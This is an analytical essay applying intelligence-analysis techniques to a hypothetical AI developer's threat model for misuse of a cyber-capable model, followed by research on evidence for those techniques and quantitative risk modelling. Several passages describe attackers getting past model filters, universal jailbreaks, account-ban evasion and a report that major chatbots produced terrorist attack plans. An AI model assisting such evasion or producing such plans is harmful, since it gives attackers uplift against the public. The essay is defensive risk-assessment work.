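Warning people about a bias does not remove it, so intelligence agencies also teach procedures that make it easier to catch. A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's assumptions and inferences visible so that others can challenge them. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) explains twelve, including the key assumptions check, analysis of competing hypotheses, red team analysis and lists of indicators. A later textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a former US intelligence officer, covers these four techniques and the pre-mortem. The book's introduction, which *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces in part, mentions that people in other fields have begun to adapt some of the techniques.

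A developer could use all five techniques to write a threat model. In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a hosted model that is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The public will get a version with filters, and 200 approved security firms will get one with fewer restrictions. The developer's staff expect most attackers to be moderately skilled criminals, and believe that filters, bans and vetting will keep them from gaining much uplift.

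### Key assumptions check

The CIA's version of this technique has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement.
2. List every premise it needs, including those that nobody has stated.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the judgement cannot do without, and note what would show each one false.

The primer uses the example of the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC. Investigators widely assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Earlier cases gave good support for some of these assumptions, but others were only possible, and it was risky for police to rule out suspects who did not fit them. The attackers turned out to be a man and a teenage boy, both black, in a blue car.

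The imaginary developer might end up with these six assumptions.

| Assumption | What it rests on | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most attackers want money | Accounts the developer banned last year | Reviewers find many attackers who spy or destroy data and never ask for payment |
| 2. Attackers cannot get equal help elsewhere | Tests of rival models three months ago | A downloadable model scores as well on the same tests |
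| 3. Harmful requests look different from defensive ones | The filter's results on requests that staff wrote | Security specialists cannot tell real examples apart without knowing who sent them |
| 4. Banned attackers cannot return cheaply | Identity checks on new accounts | Testers whom the developer bans are back within a day |
| 5. No approved firm will lose control of its access | Contracts and background checks | A firm's login turns up for sale |
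| 6. Staff will notice serious misuse in time to stop it | Response times in past cases | Testers carry out a staged attack for a week and nobody notices |

Staff had also listed the assumption that attackers would write in English. They dropped it at the fourth step, after finding that the filter worked equally well in other languages.

Writing down the support for each assumption shows where it is weak. The first is based on the attackers the developer caught, who may differ from those it missed. The fifth looks reasonable for any single firm but not for all 200 together. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its access in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. The developer should therefore plan for a leak, for example by limiting how much each firm can do in a day and watching for unusual use.

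Assumption 2 could go out of date within months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes a simulated cyberattack in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps than the best model of eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. The paper also finds that downloadable models are narrowing the gap with closed ones on cyber tasks. If a downloadable model catches up, the developer's filters will still turn away some honest customers but will protect the public much less, because attackers can use the downloadable model instead.

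### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Two weeks after release, the developer notices forty new accounts that behave alike. They could belong to security researchers, criminals or a state-backed team. Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that fits the explanation they already favour. They compare all the explanations at once, in eight steps:

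1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
4. Reconsider the explanations, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
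5. Compare the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how far the result depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

In this table, C means that the evidence is consistent with the explanation and I means that it is inconsistent.

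| Evidence | Researchers | Criminals | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts look for weaknesses in widely used software | C | C | C |
| They hide their location | C | C | C |
| Several paid with stolen cards | I | C | C |
| None took up an offer of free access for researchers | I | C | C |
| None has asked about ransoms or selling data | C | I | C |
| **Inconsistent items** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

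Three pieces of evidence fit the researcher explanation, but two of them also fit every other explanation, so those two are no reason to prefer it. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose the developer starts with a 60% chance that the accounts belong to researchers, 30% to criminals and 10% to a state-backed team. If 90% of each group would look for weaknesses in widely used software, seeing the accounts do so does not change these chances. Ten more pieces of evidence like this would not change them either, though they might make the analyst more confident.

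A row of Cs still helps distinguish between the explanations unless the evidence is equally likely under all of them. Hiding one's location is consistent with being a researcher, but perhaps only 30% of researchers do it, compared with 90% of criminals and state-backed teams. In that case, the second row would lower the chance that researchers are responsible from 60% to 33%. Before deleting a row, analysts should ask whether each group could produce that evidence and how often it would.

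The state-backed team has the fewest inconsistencies, but this doesn't make it the most likely explanation. Its lead over criminals depends entirely on the last row, the absence of questions about ransoms, and criminals might ask another model about those. Criminals also started out three times as likely, so the state-backed team would be ahead only if it were more than three times as likely as criminals to ask no such questions.

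The developer could fairly report that the accounts probably don't belong to researchers and that criminals remain somewhat more likely than a state-backed team. It can suspend the accounts in either case. It might also alert the government, since even a modest chance of a state-backed operation could justify a phone call.

### Red team analysis

In the CIA's primer, red team analysis means reasoning from the position of a particular adversary. The organiser brings together people who know the adversary's language, background and way of working. They ask what they would worry about in that position, how they would interpret the news and whose advice they would trust. Then they write a paper recommending a course of action, as the adversary might write it.

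The developer could ask investigators who have dealt with extortion gangs to write a memo about the new model from a gang leader's point of view. The memo might compare three options: trying to get past the public version's filters, using a weaker downloadable model without filters, and buying a login from someone at an approved firm. A leader who pays specialists by the week might reject the first option as too slow and buy the login. That would suggest to the developer that better filters would do little to stop this gang.

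A memo by the developer's own engineers would probably describe criminals who think like engineers. Evidence from real attackers helps to prevent this. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, and she reports that the group has used it in combat and everyday operations. Former members may not know what a group does now, but they can explain how its members chose their tools. CTC at West Point's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A team that imitates terrorists by designing the most sophisticated attack it can think of will therefore probably misrepresent how they would act.

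AI companies often use "red team" for people who look for flaws in a model or its safeguards by any means they can. The UK's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses the term even more broadly, for ways of challenging an organisation's thinking. Heuer and Pherson avoid some of the confusion by calling reasoning as the adversary "Red Hat Analysis".

The difference affects what a test can show. Suppose expert flaw-hunters spend three weeks finding a complicated way past the filter. The developer should fix the flaw, but the result is poor evidence that an ordinary criminal would have found it. Suppose a second team imitates criminals with $5,000 and ten days, and fails to get past the filter. That is reassuring about such criminals but not about a state-backed team with a year to spend. The second team might also ignore the filter and trick a customer into giving up a password. The flaw-hunters would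 miss that route if the developer had asked them to test only the model.

### Pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the pre-mortem for business projects. The leader tells the team to imagine that a plan has failed badly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure. The team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have no more, and decide what to change. Staff who would hesitate to criticise a popular plan may speak more freely once the leader has declared it a failure.

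The developer's staff might imagine that, a year after release, criminals have used the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, then write down how it happened. One person writes that the night shift saw the warning but had no authority to suspend an approved firm. Another writes that managers loosened the filter after customers complained and never tightened it again. Neither problem appears among the six assumptions, which are mostly about attackers. The developer can fix both before release by giving the night shift that authority and setting an end date for every change to the filter.

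The computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues applied the idea to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026. They imagine a future cyber, biological or chemical attack, then use current evidence to examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, from a model's development onwards, could contribute to one. The paper includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

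In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the work. The group counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from certain laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the danger to come mainly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and expects the attackers to use either a closed model with poor safeguards or a model with downloadable weights.

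If he is right about the models, improving safeguards on the best-protected model would do less to prevent an attack than improving them on the least-protected model that is still capable enough. The imaginary developer should compare its safeguards with those of its rivals, because attackers will do the same. The expectation also supports stricter checks before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model. The pre-mortem also covers distributors and governments, so it points to some failures that a developer cannot prevent by itself, such as a hosting site that keeps offering a model after its dangers become known.

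A prediction is falsifiable only if people can agree on what would prove it wrong. If someone used a closed model in an attack, almost everyone would call its safeguards poor because they had failed. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office prompted them. If all four count as poorly safeguarded, Casper's expectation covers most of the models that a terrorist would be likely to use. Defining "poor" beforehand, for instance as a failure rate on a fixed set of requests, would make his expectation much easier to test.

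The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks also leaves out conventional attacks such as bombings. The plans that the investigators obtained included bombings in US cities, and a bombing could easily cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. That seems sensible because terrorists have usually preferred conventional attacks, although a company may find it harder to add much protection against them, since information about them is more widely available.

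People may also treat the scenario in a pre-mortem as evidence of the threat. A pre-mortem assumes that the failure happened, so it can't show how likely the failure is. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises reports that AI companies are rehearsing for a catastrophic cyberattack, and argues that people in cybersecurity debates have long treated such scenarios as evidence. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose writing catastrophic scenarios and estimating their likelihood in separate, independent steps. The developer could follow this by asking people who did not help to write the hospital scenario to estimate its probability.

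### Lists of indicators

An indicator is an observable event, named in advance, that would show an adversary's behaviour or capability has changed. In the CIA's method, analysts start with several hypotheses or scenarios and list what they would expect to see under each. They then check the lists regularly to see which scenario best fits events as they develop.

The developer can turn its assumptions into indicators. For assumption 2, the indicator might be a downloadable model that completes at least 80% as many test tasks as the developer's model. For assumption 4, it might be the price of resold accounts falling by half, which would suggest that attackers have found a cheap way through the identity checks. For assumption 5, it might be a single approved firm's login being sold in a criminal market.

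The developer should test indicators the same way as the evidence in the competing-hypotheses table. Blocked requests per thousand users, measured with an unchanged filter, would be a better indicator than the total number of blocked requests, which also rises with new customers or a stricter filter. A popular course on computer security might still raise the rate, so the developer should look for a second sign that students would not produce, such as the use of stolen payment cards.

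Each indicator needs a threshold, someone to check it and a planned response. The CIA team that waited for X, Y and then Z in 1973 had signs to watch for but kept postponing its response. If the developer writes down that one stolen login will trigger a review of all 200 firms within two days, its staff will find it harder to decide later that one login is not enough.

### The finished threat model

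The results should go in one short document that states each judgement, the main alternative, how likely the judgement is, how much confidence the evidence deserves and when staff will review it. Here is part of the imaginary developer's pre-release document.

| Judgement | Main alternative | Likelihood | Confidence | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attackers want money | Spies are common but escape notice | Likely | Low: rests on attackers the developer caught | Three months after release |
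| Downloadable models offer attackers much less help | An equally capable one is already available | Likely | Moderate: direct tests, but three months old | Monthly, and after any major release |
| The filter can separate harmful requests from defensive ones | Skilled attackers ask the same questions as defenders | Realistic possibility | Low: staff wrote the test requests | Before release, after a test with outside specialists |
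| Staff will notice within a day if an approved firm loses control of its access | A leak lasts for weeks | Realistic possibility | Low: nobody has tested it | Before release, after a staged leak |
| Banned attackers need more than a week to return | They already have spare accounts | Unlikely | Moderate: testers returned within two days | After changes to the identity checks |

Likelihood and confidence need separate columns because two estimates can give the same likelihood but rest on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has tested a fair coin can be very confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give a 50% chance that a state-backed team will try to use the model, but only because they have almost no evidence. One more toss should hardly change the coin estimate, while a single good report could completely change the estimate about the team.

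*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a similar format to assess how conflicts between smaller powers could affect terrorism. It assesses, with low confidence, that there is a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination increases how often terrorists attempt catastrophic attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Its confidence is moderate for AI-assisted planning. The likelihood terms match a British government scale on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50% and "likely or probable" means 55% to 75%. The developer should include such a scale in its document, since readers may otherwise take "realistic possibility" to mean anything from 5% to 60%.

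Every judgement also needs a review date because, as the CIA warns in the primer's introduction, non-state groups can adapt faster than the people who monitor them. With a fixed date, someone reviews the judgement even if no indicator has changed, and a change in an indicator can bring the review forward. In the imaginary case, two reviews are due before release. If the staged leak shows that staff would take ten days to notice a stolen login, the developer could delay the less restricted version or offer it to 20 firms instead of 200.

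## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgement?

After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work. Agencies had adopted most of them because they looked sensible, and few people had tested whether analysts who used them were right more often. Researchers have since run several experiments on one technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and it performed poorly. They have hardly tested most of the others.

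### The techniques in real reports

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND pilot study, examined 63 documents from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only 18 showed any sign of a structured technique. The reviewers judged that these 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the analysts who wrote the rest tended to assume that current trends would continue.

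The reviewers did not check which forecasts came true. They also knew which documents used a technique, and the analysts who chose to use one may have had more time or a question better suited to it. Many analysts consider the techniques too slow for short deadlines, and a third of 80 analysts at one US agency reported never using them.

Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve core techniques in 2017 and concluded that ACH was effective, with a "highly credible evidence base". *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) rejects that conclusion because the early experiments were small, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of these experiments, which had 24 participants. ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring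 evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no intelligence experience. The experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with. Coulthart's view had some support, since Artner and colleagues describe a military study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments but had little effect in the other.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

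Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. One group took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then used it, while the other could use any method. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve clues about the man, such as his languages, and what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

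*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to changes in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
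| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The difference in average error was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that ACH makes people less accurate. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so both groups appear to have done poorly.

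ACH helped analysts recognise useful clues but did not improve their probabilities. One likely reason is that ACH ranks explanations by the evidence against them and has no step for considering how common each one was at the start. In this task, an analyst who weighed all twelve clues perfectly but ignored the population shares would rank the least likely tribe, Acanda, first at 36%, ahead of Conda at 33%.

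Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after a short course, which may differ from ACH as Heuer designed it. The results are still relevant to a developer, whose staff would probably get a short course too.

### Later trials

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a case based on the reports about Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the tendency to give evidence more weight because of when it arrives. But her experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

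Two larger trials were no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Those who used ACH gave no more coherent probabilities than those who did not. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias, then let them choose what to ask about a criminal suspect. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated his guilt similarly. Only about a third of those taught ACH used its table.

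The table's layout may be part of the problem. In a study of 161 staff and students at a British university, those who saw the explanations down the side of the table were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them across the top, as in ACH. A developer could easily make this change, but the tasks had only two explanations each and nobody seems to have repeated the result.

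Many analysts may also not have the weakness that ACH is meant to correct. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides without any training in ACH, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

### Trading one error for another

Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, argue that even a technique that works as intended can make judgement worse. Most biases have an opposite. For example, people can be too confident or too cautious, and a warning against overconfidence helps only those who are overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts had mostly been too cautious. A course warning against overconfidence would probably have made those forecasts less accurate.

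Their other objection concerns noise, the scatter between judgements that ought to agree. ACH leaves many choices to the user, including what "inconsistent" means. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with three analysts who agree about the evidence. Five items count mildly against explanation A, and three count more strongly against explanation B. All three analysts score A at −5. The one who readily gives an item −2 scores B at −6 and prefers A. The one who reserves −2 for extreme cases scores B at −3 and prefers B. The third gives two items −2 and one −1, and gets a tie. (The paper accidentally reverses the first two rankings.)

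The average squared error of a set of estimates is the square of their shared bias plus the square of their scatter (standard deviation). A technique that reduces bias but increases scatter therefore lowers this error only if the squared bias falls by more than the squared scatter rises. Suppose a team's estimates are 10 points too high on average, with a scatter of 10 points. Their average squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. A technique that removes the bias completely but raises the scatter to 15 points gives 0 + 225 = 225, which is slightly worse.

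However, if a team averages three people's independent estimates, the scatter part of the error falls to a third. The error is then about 133 without the technique and 75 with it. A technique that replaces bias with noise can therefore help a team that averages its members' estimates, even if it would make the estimate of someone working alone less accurate.

### What pre-mortems have been shown to do

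*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), an experiment cited in support of the pre-mortem, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. It did not test whether those reasons were correct predictions. Gary Klein cited the experiment in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 when he claimed that the pre-mortem makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and supporters of the technique often repeat his claim.

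In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, and the experiment could not determine whether they were.

A longer list of possible failures is still useful to a developer looking for gaps in its safeguards. If a pre-mortem produces 13 possible failures instead of 10, and one of the extra three is a gap that staff can close before release, the pre-mortem was worth the hour it took.

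### Training, averaging and recalibration

There is better evidence that other methods improve accuracy. From 2011, the US intelligence community sponsored four years of forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political and economic events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The improvement is modest but requires little training. It would lower a forecaster's score from 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19, where lower scores are better.

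Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, reports in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The team combined training, group discussion, the selection of talented forecasters and statistical adjustment, so these figures don't show the effect of any one method. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examines how training, teamwork and the selection of talent each helped, and finds that all three worked partly by reducing noise. This supports the complaint that intelligence agencies have concentrated too much on bias.

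An organisation can also correct estimates after people have made them. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, a drop of 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging just three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging.

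These reductions look less impressive compared with very simple answers. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 13 points, lower than the typical adjusted analyst's. Using the population shares would have brought it down to about 10, almost as low as the error from averaging all 50 analysts. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme answers. Averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not have done if the answers were random.

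Recalibration uses a forecaster's past record to correct new estimates. If the events that a team calls 70% likely have happened 85% of the time, its next 70% estimate should be raised to 85%. Mandel and Barnes found that recalibration substantially reduced the excess caution in the Canadian forecasts. Recalibration requires a long record of forecasts with known results, which few AI developers have for misuse.

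The percentages in these studies can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks differ in how far error can fall. The tribe task had an exact answer, so the error could in principle fall to zero, but even a perfect forecaster of real events sometimes gets a poor Brier score, because unlikely things happen.

### A record that others can check

Many defenders of structured techniques value them for benefits that accuracy tests do not measure. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that "the value lies in what they make visible". A commander who can see the assumptions behind an estimate can judge how robust it is. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that set out four key assumptions, the evidence for and against each, and what would follow if that assumption were wrong. A reader who disagreed could see exactly where, which is hard to do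 with a smooth essay.

The tribe experiment gives this argument mixed support. All 25 ACH users showed working that Dhami and colleagues could compare with the analysts' conclusions, but only 16 of the other analysts did. Nine of the ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, while all 16 of the others were consistent. Someone auditing a threat model should therefore check that the final judgement follows from the table, because the analyst may have relied little on the table when making the decision.

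Disagreement is also easier to expose if people work separately first. In a small experiment, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH, and confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Engineers who already agree about the likely attacker may fill in the table together without uncovering any disagreement.

### From the laboratory to a threat model

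Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. Their argument is persuasive for the part of the work the experiment tested, turning known evidence into probabilities for known explanations. For that part, a developer would do better to apply Bayes' rule and average several people's independent answers.

The argument is weaker for the parts of a threat model that the task left out. The analysts received a complete list of tribes and truthful evidence, but a developer may not have thought of the attacker it faces, and that attacker may be trying to mislead it. A key assumptions check or a pre-mortem might help staff notice a missing attacker. No experiment described here tested that, so the reasons to use these techniques are that they take little effort and leave a record.

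Forecasting methods also lose some of their advantage outside the tournaments, where every question had a clear answer within months. A developer may never learn how many state-backed teams it missed, and it cannot score its forecasts of a catastrophe that has not happened. It can score forecasts of smaller events relevant to the same threat model, such as whether a downloadable model will match its own model within six months, or whether testers it bans will return within a week.

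Developers could also run a better trial of ACH than intelligence agencies have. They could hire testers to imitate criminals, researchers and state-backed teams on real accounts, then randomly assign reviewers to identify them with or without ACH. The developer would know which group each tester was imitating, so it could check every judgement. If each reviewer made only one judgement, the trial would need about 64 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Few companies have that many reviewers, but a smaller number could each judge dozens of accounts.

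## Can the threat from an adaptive attacker be put into numbers?

Averaging several people's independent probability estimates improves accuracy more reliably than most structured techniques do. Some researchers have combined such estimates to calculate how much harm the misuse of an AI system might cause. The usual calculation multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that the attack then succeeds, and the harm from each success.

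Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, 10% get past the safeguards, 5% of those lead to a successful attack, and each success costs its victims $2 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $2 million a year. This is an average, so it could mean one successful attack every year or ten in a single year once a decade.

Scores from tests of a model's abilities are only inputs to this calculation, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

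The threat from an adaptive attacker is difficult to calculate because the four numbers affect one another. If the developer improves its filter so that only 5% of attempts get past, the harm given by the formula halves. But attackers might respond by trying twice as often, which would leave the harm unchanged. They might also give up, or move to another company's model, where this developer's calculation no longer counts them.

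### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate how far safeguards discourage attackers by measuring the time it takes to evade them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer works through four steps:

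1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Hired testers try to get answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils over time, and adds extra time for every account ban the tester would have received.
3. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, both with no AI assistant and with an unprotected one. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to persist.
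4. The developer adds the evasion time to the time an attacker would need with the unprotected assistant, and calculates how many attackers would still succeed.

The yearly risk is R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers will spend. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

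In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Only those who persist long enough can succeed, each with a 10% chance, and each success causes 100 units of harm.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 50 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 10 |

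The safeguards add 40 days and cut the uplift from 46 units to 6. But the result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which the developer can't measure by paying testers. If 30% of attackers would carry on for 60 days, the uplift with safeguards would be 26 units.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards after someone released a universal jailbreak, an easy method that works on any request. With their example settings, which are not a forecast, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit because attackers needed time to act on the answers. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be quick enough. However, the simulation keeps the number of attempts constant, although news of a working jailbreak could attract more attackers and shorten the delay. A month would also be far too slow for attacks that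 take only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve that problem.

The method allows for attackers who learn. Testers keep looking for weaknesses after release and can use whatever attackers could find or buy online, so the estimated evasion time falls when a new trick spreads. But the method leaves out other kinds of adaptation, because it fixes the number of attempts per year and assumes attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. For the number of attempts, that would mean choosing a high figure. Such caution doesn't help with attackers who switch to a rival's model, because the developer's own figure falls when they leave, even if they cause just as much harm.

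### Scenarios and expert estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a broader method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They start from complete attack scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, these categories allow 560 combinations, from which they chose a small set using past incidents and expert advice. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every necessary step, and the damage.

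The researchers first estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident records where they exist. They then ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test task but nothing harder. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers and estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total yearly damage.

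*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and estimated that the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. This is weak evidence about the size of the threat. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack by organised criminals on small and medium-sized businesses. It could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers had a language model play five security specialists to produce estimates on a larger scale. When they compared the two groups, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

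Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, which is difficult when they describe risk only in phrases like "significant risk". In an earlier check on the method, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

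Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't model how the number of attackers rises with the chance of success. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attackers, and their chance of success is either 10% or 30%, with each value equally likely. If the two quantities are unrelated, the average is 40 successful attacks. If the higher chance of success always attracts the larger number of attackers, the average rises to 50, and the chance of the worst outcome, 90 successful attacks, doubles from 25% to 50%.

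### The objection from terrorism research

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. Experts estimated the probability of each stage of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it, and computer models combined these probabilities with estimates of the consequences. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review DHS requested, found mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how DHS represented terrorists' behaviour.

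Five members of the review committee summarised the criticism in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They object that DHS treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. They argue that the same method would have made the September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because it would have multiplied the deaths by small probabilities for the choice of target and weapon.

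Any one combination of target and weapon is unlikely, so it can be correct to give each a small probability, as long as the total includes all of them. But it is a mistake to spread the probability as if terrorists chose at random. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, of which one would kill 1,000 people and the others 10 each. A random choice would kill about 20 people on average, but terrorists who could identify and carry out the worst attack would kill 1,000.

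DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but committee member Gerald Brown was still criticising the department's approach three years later. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that attackers observe defences and choose accordingly, so attack probabilities are not fixed facts for a defender to estimate.

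In a simple example, an attacker has two routes and is equally likely to use either. Each has a 0.6 chance of success, and a success causes 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 for each route, or 60 in total. The defender then cuts the chance of success on one route to 0.1. If the attacker still chooses evenly between them, the expected harm falls to 5 + 30 = 35. But an attacker who notices the change will always take the other route, which brings the expected harm back to 60. The safeguard then prevents none of the 25 units of harm it appeared to prevent.

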